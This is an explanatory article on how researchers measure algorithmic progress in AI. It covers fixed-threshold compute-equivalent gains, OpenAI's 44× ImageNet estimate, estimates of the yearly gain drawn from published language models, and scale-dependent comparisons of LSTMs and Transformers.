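# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI: fixed performance thresholds and compute-equivalent gains

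## What OpenAI measured in 2020 and what a fixed threshold leaves out

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to fit a model to its data, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Developers can improve a model by using more compute, or by using compute more efficiently through a better network design, a better training procedure or (in many estimates) better data. Forecasters try to separate the two because a laboratory with a better method can match an earlier result with less compute, or achieve a new one with the same amount.

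One of the first estimates of algorithmic progress in modern neural networks came from OpenAI. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in the field, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× per year. Moore's law, the rule of thumb for improvement in computing hardware, would have given an 11× gain over the same seven years. Most researchers found the 44× surprisingly high, but Hernandez and Brown thought it was probably too low, and much of their reasoning depends on where on the performance scale the measurement is taken.

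### Two gains from one pair of curves

When researchers train the same kind of model several times, each time with more compute, its performance usually rises along a smooth curve. A curve fitted to these results is called a scaling law. If compute is on the horizontal axis, a better method's curve lies further to the left, because the method needs less compute to reach the same score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes the gain in its Gradient Updates newsletter as the horizontal distance between the two curves. The compute axis is logarithmic, so this distance shows how many times less compute the better method needs.

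That ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues define it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the simplest case, which Ho and colleagues give in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given result has a gain of 2. The 44× figure is a single value of such a function. It is a fixed-performance gain, meaning the compute an old system used to reach a performance level divided by the compute a newer system needs to reach it.

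When two methods' performance curves have different slopes, the measured gain depends on the performance level at which they are compared. In an invented example, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute in FLOP, an old method scores 10(x − 15), and a new method scores 12(x − 15) + 5. An old run with x = 18, or 10¹⁸ FLOP, scores 30. The new method reaches 30 at x ≈ 17.08, which is 0.92 orders of magnitude less compute, a gain of about 8×. A new run with x = 21 scores 77, which the old method would reach only at x = 22.7. That is 1.7 orders of magnitude more compute, so the gain at this level is about 50×.

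Both numbers are correct ratios of compute at equal performance, but they are measured at different scores. In this example the gain grows tenfold for every 60 points of score. If the new method had scored 10(x − 15) + 5, with the same slope as the old one, the gain would have been about 3× at every score, and there would be no need to report where it was measured. If the new curve were flatter than the old one, the gain would be larger at the lower score. Experiments are needed to show whether real curves stay a constant distance apart, and some comparisons of language-model designs suggest that they do not.

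The 8× describes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that some model has already reached. The 50× relates to frontier progress, the improvement that better methods bring to the best models as they reach new levels of performance. Aaron Scher draws this distinction in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), and explains that catch-up progress can be calculated from the release dates, scores and compute of actual training runs. Measuring frontier progress requires a run that never took place, in this case one using the old method at about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Scher notes that if somebody had done that run, it would have become a measurement of catch-up progress. Researchers usually train the old method at several affordable sizes instead and extrapolate its curve.

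Scher gives reasons why either rate could be faster. Catch-up may be faster because followers can train on the leader's outputs and know that the result is possible. But if performance flattens out near the frontier, the old method would need a vast amount of compute to gain the last few points, so a better method would save a great deal of compute.

Forecasters often use effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. The new run in the example used 10²¹ FLOP, and the old method would have needed fifty times as much to match its performance. A forecaster who had only the catch-up figure would multiply by 8 instead of 50 and underestimate effective compute by a factor of about six.

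### Where the 44 comes from

Hernandez and Brown set their threshold at 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. They trained 16 network designs, including AlexNet, using mostly existing open-source re-implementations and the suggested training settings, with little tuning. For each design, they recorded how many epochs (full passes through the training images) it took to match AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images per epoch and the number of epochs.

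Every design saw the same 1.28 million images per epoch, so that number cancels when comparing their training compute. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 gigaflops (billions of FLOP) per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 gigaflops. The ratio of their training compute is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or 69.3 / 1.56, which is about 44. Most of that gain comes from needing about 22 times fewer epochs, and the remaining factor of two comes from using less compute per image. Better data contributed nothing to the gain, since all the networks trained on the same images.

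Six designs held the record for least compute at some point:

| Design | Year | Epochs to AlexNet's level | Gigaflops per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

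The paper's ratios are more reliable than its absolute amounts of compute. Its appendix lists AlexNet's training run as 266 "teraflop/s-days", or about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Multiplying the epochs, images and operations per image, with the usual factor of three to account for the backward pass, gives about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The unit appears to be mislabelled, and the run used somewhere between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP. The error doesn't change the 44× ratio, because it affects every row equally.

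The trend tracks only the networks that reached AlexNet's accuracy with less compute than any earlier network, not the typical new network. Two later designs, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, although VGG-11's final accuracy was clearly higher. The 16-month halving time therefore describes how fast the lowest known compute requirement fell, based on six data points.

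Hernandez and Brown also looked more briefly at other cases. At the level of ResNet-50, a 2015 network with 92.9% top-5 accuracy, they found a 10× gain over four years and a halving time of 17 months. For English-to-French translation, they compared Seq2Seq, an early neural translation system, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Transformer's full training run took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it passed Seq2Seq's level a fifth of the way through. That is a 61× gain in three years, with the compute required halving every six months.

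The remaining two cases are weaker evidence because each involves a single group improving its own recent work. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at Go with 8× less compute a year later. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 to the same skill with 5× less compute two months later (three, according to OpenAI's announcement). Some of the original Dota 2 compute was also spent adapting to rule changes that the game's publisher made about every two weeks, so the 5× saving doesn't come entirely from better algorithms.

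### The case that 44× is too low

AlexNet is the baseline, so its gain is 1. No earlier system had reached 79.1%, and reaching it by scaling up 2011 methods might have taken an enormous amount of compute. The 44× excludes whatever AlexNet saved relative to that hypothetical run, because a series of this kind can begin only once a system has reached the threshold. OpenAI's announcement compares the pattern to the "tick-tock" cycle of chip-making: a new capability first takes a lot of compute, and refinement then reduces the amount needed, which is the only part a fixed threshold measures.

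Hernandez and Brown suggest that the new capabilities a fixed threshold leaves out might represent a further gain of 100× or more. For example, they imagine scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, and guess that this could easily need 1,000 times the compute or more. Both figures are guesses, and the argument sets no limit on how old the method used for comparison can be. Any modern system shows an astronomical gain over brute-force search. Hernandez and Brown recognize this, and advise looking at the whole curve in such cases instead of quoting a ratio that may not mean much.

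OpenAI's table includes a more modest example. ResNet-50 needed 8 epochs at 3.86 gigaflops per image to match AlexNet's accuracy, a gain of only 2.2×. With further training it reached 92.8%, while AlexNet finished its 90 epochs at about 79%. Because AlexNet never reached 92.8%, the two models' compute can't be compared at that level. The 2.2× figure alone makes ResNet-50 look like a minor improvement.

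The figure may also be too low because researchers usually tune a network for its final performance. AlexNet's final accuracy set the threshold, while the later networks had to stop training far below their best. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a size that better suited the threshold, its efficiency there rose 2.1×. It is less clear that the headline figure needs a similar correction, since their tests suggested that EfficientNet-b0 and ShuffleNet v2 were already close to the right size. They also believed that their copy of AlexNet had better starting weights than the 2012 original, which would make the measured gain slightly too small.

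OpenAI's researchers also made a calculation that they label more speculative than the rest of their 2020 paper. An earlier OpenAI analysis had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by 25, the best efficiency gain by 2018 (achieved by ShuffleNet), to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute for the largest experiments.

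The product may have the problem shown in the two-curve example. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by how much compute it would have taken to scale up 2012 models until they reached 2018's capabilities, which were at the frontier. But the 25× was measured at AlexNet's level, and the paper doesn't measure the gain at the frontier directly. If the efficiency gain was larger there, 25 is too small a multiplier. Hernandez and Brown did think it was an underestimate, because gains in translation were faster and the figure left out the contribution of new capabilities. They also acknowledged that one image benchmark might not represent AI in general, but judged that uncertainty to be the smaller effect.

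### The case that it is too high

The 44× gain depends partly on how long AlexNet's makers chose to train it. The network had reached 78.8% accuracy by epoch 62, and the last 28 epochs added another 0.3 of a percentage point. If training had stopped at epoch 62, the gain would be 30×. That would lengthen the halving time by only a month or two, because 44× is about five and a half halvings over seven years and 30× is about five.

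The learning-rate schedule is a bigger problem. The learning rate sets how large a step the network takes at each update, and the standard schedule cuts it tenfold every 30 epochs. With that schedule, many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, right after the first cut, which suggests that the schedule determined the result. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the decline for every model except AlexNet, which often raised measured efficiency by 2 to 4 times. This choice is defensible because a better schedule is itself a better method, and the newer networks would otherwise have been at a disadvantage. But AlexNet kept its original schedule, and an adjustment that Hernandez and Brown call minimal changed the result by as much as several years of the trend. The adjustment probably affects the middle of the series more than the end, because the EfficientNet figure came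 from that network's own designers, who had shortened its warm-up phase from five epochs to one.

The count also covers only the final training run. EfficientNet owes part of its design to an automated search over possible networks, and the compute for that search appears nowhere in its four epochs. (Some other advances made networks easier to train and so saved on failed attempts, which the count leaves out as well.)

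The 2020 study also covered only tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which the field already agreed that progress had been large. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates on similar tasks but said it was an open question whether those rates held more widely. The 16-month figure therefore may not apply to AI as a whole.

### How one forecast used the trend

The best-known forecast to rely on the number was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used quantities from biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, and then estimated when someone could afford it. She modelled algorithmic progress as a steady fall in the compute required. Her main source for the speed of that fall was Hernandez and Brown's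 paper, alongside Katja Grace's 2013 survey of progress in six areas of computing, which the researcher Paul Christiano had summarised for her as halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra assumed a slower trend, with the compute requirement halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the biological anchor, and a cap on total future improvement. She reasoned that image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, so large groups of researchers can optimise for it directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could directly optimise the compute needed to train one, and any reductions would have to come from other work. Such a model might also need progress on several partly separate problems at once, such as vision, language and motor control. She said that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other, and that some readers would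 find it more reasonable to adjust in the opposite direction.

Scott Alexander thinks she should have made that adjustment. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, he asked why a forecast that got so much right had put its central date in the 2050s, and mainly blamed its underestimate of algorithmic progress. He says the report assumed about 30% a year, while the true figure was about 200%, based on Epoch AI's later estimates. He argues that measured progress is fast on hard tasks, such as those at the frontier, and slow on easy ones, as matching AlexNet had become, because researchers have already found the simple improvements.

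Part of that error came from Cotra's own downward adjustment. Halving every 16 months is about 70% a year, and she assumed 30%. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the gap between her 30% and Epoch AI's 200%. The rest is the gap between Hernandez and Brown's figure and Epoch AI's, and it isn't clear that difficulty explains it. Alexander calls AlexNet a task, but it is a model, and the task was ImageNet classification. When Hernandez and Brown measured a much harder performance level on ImageNet, the halving time went from 16 months to 17. For translation it was six months. On their few data points, the rate depended more on the task than on the performance level. However, models had already passed both ImageNet levels by the time they measured them, so neither result shows the rate of progress at the frontier.

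## Estimates from small samples of published models

Hernandez and Brown trained their old and new networks themselves. Few researchers can afford to do that with large language models, so most later estimates rely on models that companies and universities had already trained. For each model, researchers need a release date, a performance score and an estimate of training compute. Many developers don't disclose their compute, and most recent benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) become too easy within a year or two, so few models have all three figures. The resulting estimates range from less than 3× to almost 60× per year.

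### Two ways to calculate a yearly rate

One method tracks how the compute needed to reach a fixed performance level changes over time. Researchers choose a level, or a narrow band of scores, and find the first model that reached it. They then keep each later model that reached it with less compute than any model before. They plot the logarithm of compute against release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the rate of catch-up progress. Hernandez and Brown used much the same method to find their 16-month halving time. A halving time of T months equals a gain of 2^(12/T) per year, so 16 months is 1.7×, 12 months is 2× and 6 months is 4×.

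The other method fits an equation to all the models at once, including those that set no record. In a simple version,

capability = k · log(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises when the logarithm of compute rises by one, and b is the part of a model's capability that its compute doesn't explain. If newer models have a higher b, they do more with the same compute. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives the equivalent yearly rise in log compute.

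The answer depends heavily on k. If capability rises by g per year and the natural logarithm of compute rises by f, then compute accounts for k·f of the rise and b accounts for the rest, g − k·f. Dividing that remainder by k gives the logarithm of the yearly gain:

log(gain) = g/k − f

Suppose that the best models gain 0.55 units of capability a year while their compute grows 4.5×, which makes f about 1.5. If k is 0.20, the logarithm of the gain is 2.75 − 1.5 = 1.25, and the gain is 3.5× per year. If k is 0.12, the logarithm is 4.58 − 1.5 = 3.08, and the gain is about 22× per year. With a lower k, extra compute raises capability less, so more of the rise must come from b. Matching each unit of b would also take a larger increase in compute.

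### ImageNet and early language models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the equation method to ImageNet, the image collection that Hernandez and Brown had used. Using 124 published models, they treated accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for the number of training images. Each curve could also rise with the calendar year. They found a halving time of 8.95 months (95% interval 3.55 to 25.4 months), or 2.5× per year (1.4× to 10×).

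Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons why their rate was faster than the 16-month trend, but neither seems sufficient. The first was that AlexNet's performance is an easy level to reach, which makes algorithmic progress look slower. Yet their own estimate for 60% top-1 accuracy (where only a model's first guess counts), slightly below AlexNet's 63%, was still a halving time of 7.7 months. The second was that their method captures improvements in the software libraries that run networks on chips. Those libraries make the chips work faster but don't change the number of operations, which is what Hernandez and Brown counted. The samples also differed, because Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks designed by automated search, which would seem to exclude EfficientNet, the source of the 44× figure. With an interval this wide, the two estimates may not actually conflict.

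They also showed that the single-level method can be very unreliable near the top of the scale. The estimated halving time was 5.4 months at 84% accuracy but only 0.67 months (about 20 days) at 88%, which implies a gain of roughly 250,000× per year. Early models might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach such a level, so nearly all of the improvement counts as algorithmic.

The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, on which Anson Ho of Epoch AI was a lead author. Ho's team collected more than 400 models, and 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023, had enough information to use. They scored each model on how well it predicted the next piece of text in standard collections such as WikiText, taken from Wikipedia. Their equation had separate terms for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount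 of training data, and each term improved at a steady rate over time.

The team tried about 90 versions of this equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7× per year, and the interval (1.8× to 6.3×) just excludes the 2020 rate of 1.7×. When they pooled the ten best versions, the central estimate rose only slightly, to 2.9×, but the interval widened to 1.6×–256×.

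The data are thin in places, especially before 2017. Without Transformer-based models, the team got a halving time of 8.8 months with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months, too wide to establish any progress. Their trend also implies a 22,000× gain between 2014 and 2023, although nothing in the dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000×. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, later found a bug in their code. Fixing it made little difference, but with updated data Epoch AI now gives a central estimate of 3× and an interval of 1.5× to 64×. This interval and the ImageNet interval both contain the 2020 rate of 1.7×, so neither study rules it out.

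### Newer models and fewer families

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale to track progress after individual benchmarks become too easy. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

They then estimated k from three families of Meta models, with four models in each. Models in the same family share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in size, so k reflects the effect of compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) gives a gain of about 6× per year.

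Ho and colleagues also calculated how fast b rose among models that set a new record for b itself. These models have the highest algorithmic quality, meaning that they do the most with their compute, even if they are small and far from the best overall. The central estimate for them was about 9×. The choice of family made a larger difference:

| Family used for k | k | Gain per year, record capability | Gain per year, record algorithmic quality |
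|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8× (6× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 4× (3× to 6×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |

The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, but they had no strong reason to exclude it and kept it in the average.

Other methods gave both higher and lower estimates. Estimating k from all models together, instead of within families, raised it to 0.22 and cut the yearly gain to 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×). This k is probably too high, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, so some of the effect of better methods is counted as an effect of compute. A regression that included each model's release date gave 20× (7× to 40×). The single-level method gave a median of about 10×, but its results ranged from 2× to 400×. It gave 3× per year for capability scores between 0.9 and 1.2 and 400×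 for scores between 1.2 and 1.5, with about ten models in each band.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability differently, using time horizons estimated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. They combined the growth in time horizons with the growth in compute, using the same subtraction as in the formula above, and got 3.5× per year, with an interval of 1.9× to 37×. Their equivalent of k came from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does.

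The highest estimates come from Scher, who applied the single-level method to models from 2023 to 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He fitted a separate line for each level of the index, in steps of five points. The median rate was 16× per year, and the weighted geometric mean, with weights he chose by judgement, was 57×.

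Much of the difference between those two figures comes from one level, a score of 45. Six models successively lowered the compute needed to reach it between February and September 2025, and the line through them falls 30,000× per year. Without that level, the weighted mean would be about 25×. Overall, Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for Scher's result. Scher removed both and got a weighted mean of 44× and the same median of 16×, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still thought the method unreliable because its results varied so widely and depended on choices that shouldn't matter much. He also noted that developers may tune later models to the benchmarks. But he agreed that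 3× was too low for catch-up progress. He forecast that the compute needed to score 65 would fall about 13× in the year to September 2026, which Scher also considered quite likely.

Expressed as yearly gains, the main estimates are:

| Source | Models | Method | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Six record-setting image networks | Single level | 1.7× | None given |
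| Erdil and Besiroglu | 124 ImageNet models | Equation | 2.5× | 1.4× to 10× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, recomputed | Language models, 2012–2023 | Equation | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Models with METR time horizons | Equation | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
| Ho and colleagues | Models scored on combined benchmarks | Equation, k from families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Same | Single level | 10× | 2× to 400× |
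| Ho and colleagues | Same | Regression on date and compute | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | Single level | 16× or 57× | 2× to 200× (80%, for his overall guess of 20×) |

### When developers differ in skill

In an extreme case that Ho and colleagues mention, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹² over a year, or about 240 million×. Compounding also magnifies small errors. If the true ratio were 2.5 instead of 5, the yearly gain would be about 60,000×. Some or all of the fivefold gap may also reflect a difference in how efficiently the two companies train models, rather than a month of progress across the field.

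Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that differences like this can also bias the equation method. The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats methods as improving only with time, so all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In practice, some developers have better methods than others, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

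If the developers with better methods also use more compute and data, the effect of scale in the fitted equation (the role played by k) includes part of the effect of those methods. The estimated effect of scale is then too high, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. But a company with better methods might instead need less data to stay ahead of its rivals, in which case the published estimate of algorithmic progress would be too high. Whitfill finds both possibilities plausible and does not settle on a direction for the bias.

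Whitfill did find one sign of overestimation. In controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same, the exponent for the benefit of more data is about 0.37, but the 2024 language-model study estimated it at about 0.04. The study divides by this exponent to calculate its rate of progress, so it could be overstating the rate by a factor of nine. That factor applies to the growth rate rather than the yearly multiple, so applying it to the whole estimate would reduce 2.7× per year to about 1.12×. Whitfill describes this as a first-pass calculation, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho's team attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

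Whitfill also simulated the bias, using the study's real dataset sizes and dates and an assumed true rate of 45% a year for data efficiency. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

Estimating k within a single family largely avoids this problem, because the models in a family share methods. But the result then depends on only two or three families. Both studies that took this approach used Llama 3.1, which gave such a high rate in the table above.

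### Whether similar estimates confirm each other

Several published figures are close to 3× or 4× per year. Their agreement could suggest that they are roughly right despite their separate weaknesses, but Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it is a coincidence. He compares the 8-month halving time for language models (2.8× per year), a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a 3× estimate from a separate paper by Gundlach and colleagues on the price of using AI.

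According to Byrnes, these figures measure different things. He attributes most of the first figure to a few one-off changes whose benefits grow with training scale. He suspects Amodei's figure includes work to keep chips busy as computing clusters grow. Suppose a company buys more chips, utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company counts that as a 1.5× algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice. The third figure concerns the cost of running a model, not training it, and Byrnes thinks it comes mainly from distillation, which means training small models on the outputs of larger ones.

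Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and a correction to how developers balance model size and data, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably saved less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts better data and hardware-specific optimisation in separate categories. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and his numbers are mostly rough judgements. His case against Amodei is also weaker than his case about the price estimate. He finds 4× per year implausible partly because it would compound to 16,000× over seven years, but Amodei gave 4× as the current rate and said that progress had probably sped up since 2020.

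In a February 2026 survey of the evidence for Epoch AI, Anson Ho responded to doubts of this kind, though he didn't name Byrnes. He thought it unlikely that several methods would all point to rapid progress by chance. As a more direct example, he noted that gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same amount of training compute. He calculated that this implies a gain of 2× to 5× per year. His best guess for the overall rate was 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. That rate includes gains from post-training, the training that follows a model's main pass over text. Most published estimates capture those gains only in part.

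Ho conceded that the assumption that all developers have equally good methods is "clearly false" and that Whitfill's objection is potentially devastating for his own paper. His argument from agreement is also weak because the estimates aren't independent. The three studies from 2025 all used Epoch AI's compute data. Ho also cites Amodei's figure, but that doesn't answer Byrnes's complaint that the figure measures something else. The GPT-3 comparison is more persuasive because it holds compute fixed, but it covers one pair of models on one test and doesn't separate better methods from better data.

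## Why the measured gain depends on training scale

Published models differ in methods, data and developers' skill all at once. To avoid this problem, Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs themselves, on the same text and at a range of sizes, to find the inventions behind the 22,000× gain implied by the 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models*. At the small sizes their budget allowed, the inventions they examined produced a gain of only about 20×. They argue that most of the remainder appears only in much larger training runs.

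### How a gain can grow with compute

Two methods' scaling laws determine the compute-equivalent gain f(C), where C is the old method's compute. Language-model researchers usually compare methods by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss tends to fall as a power of compute, towards a floor E that no amount of training can remove. For an old and a new method,

L = E + A₀ · C^(−a₀) and L = E + A₁ · C^(−a₁)

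Setting the two losses equal and solving for the new method's compute gives

f(C) = (A₀/A₁)^(1/a₁) · C^(1 − a₀/a₁)

If the two exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute.

The old method in the main comparison is the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, the leading design for language models until about 2017. An LSTM processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. A Transformer instead computes direct links between each token and the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. With those values, f grows as C^0.28, so the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

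### What the small runs showed

The models had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and all of them trained on C4, a public collection of web text. Gundlach and colleagues first tested refinements to the Transformer with ablations, in which they put one older component back into a modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. In a model with 3.6 million parameters, a newer arrangement of the normalisation layers (which keep the model's internal values in a steady range) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%. They also found that the papers proposing such refinements usually reported larger gains than later comparisons did.

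These gains don't multiply. Based on the separate results, reverting four refinements together should have reduced compute efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. The combined gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer was 7.9×, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7×. The proposed explanation is that an old component may work worse inside a modern model than it did alongside the other components of its time. Multiplying published improvements to estimate a decade of progress will therefore probably give too high a total.

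The 7.9× gain applies at a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. At a lower loss of 4.4, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer. The gain from the refinements grew little with scale, since the Transformer's scaling exponent was 0.089 without them and 0.093 with them.

The other change that depends on scale is a correction to how developers divide their compute. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a fixed amount of compute can go toward a larger model or more data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, their rule gives a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers recommended increasing size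 and data about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. This is known as the Chinchilla rule, after one of their models.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated, rather than measured, how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes, assuming that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct. Their formula gives almost no waste near 10¹⁹ FLOP, a factor of 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The mistake therefore wasted little compute until training runs became very large, which may be part of the reason why the correction took until 2022, as Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

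### The same inventions at two scales

Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to about 10²² FLOP, their "compute frontier" for 2023, which they take from the trend among notable models. They estimate that an LSTM would have needed about 3,360 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained at that scale. The total has three factors:

- 352× for the move from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by the Kaplan rule
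- 3.7× for the Chinchilla correction
- 2.6× for changes that they treat as equally useful at every scale

The last factor is roughly 1.33× from the refinements multiplied by an assumed 2× from mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. Earlier versions of the paper gave 6,930× for 2012 to 2023 and 21,400× by 2025, and some later work still relies on those totals.

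The 3,360× figure starts from the Transformer's compute, whereas f(C) starts from the LSTM's. As in the two-curve example, the starting point changes the measured gain a lot. By the published fits, a Transformer could match a 10²²-FLOP LSTM with a few hundred times less compute, but an LSTM would need a few thousand times more compute to match a 10²²-FLOP Transformer.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions give a gain of about 20×. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, that averages 1.3× per year, compared with 2.1× per year for the 3,360× gain. The 1.3× average makes progress look steadier than it was, because most of the 20× gain came from a single invention in 2017.

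A study that models algorithmic progress as a function of time can easily count the effect of growing compute as new inventions. In an example from Byrnes, developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, when the switch is worth some factor N, and then only make their models bigger. If the switch is worth 10N at 2025's scale, a comparison with LSTMs shows another tenfold gain over the seven years, or about 39% a year, although nobody has improved the algorithms.

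The measured rate therefore depends on the reference algorithm, the older method that serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2× (0% growth) relative to "dense" Transformers, in which every token uses the whole model. A fast rate measured against an old baseline is not evidence that anyone is improving on the current method.

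### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest Transformer run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude less than the 10²² FLOP that the study assumes for 2023. The LSTM curve must be extrapolated even further, to above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer at 10²². The largest models in 2023 used far more than 10²² FLOP, as GPT-3 already had in 2020, so applying the result to them would require extrapolating further still.

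Small errors in the exponents lead to large errors in the total when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they let the whole curve move, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The narrower range is more informative because the wider one includes curves that no longer fit the runs. But even the narrower range includes the older estimate of 22,000×, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of that estimate remains unexplained. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total.

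A more basic worry is that the LSTM may have been poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach's team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They started from a strong 2017 recipe and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They also switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, which alone cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap with the Transformer or even change the slope. Researchers similarly long considered SGD, an older training method, much worse for Transformers, until they found settings that nearly closed the gap.

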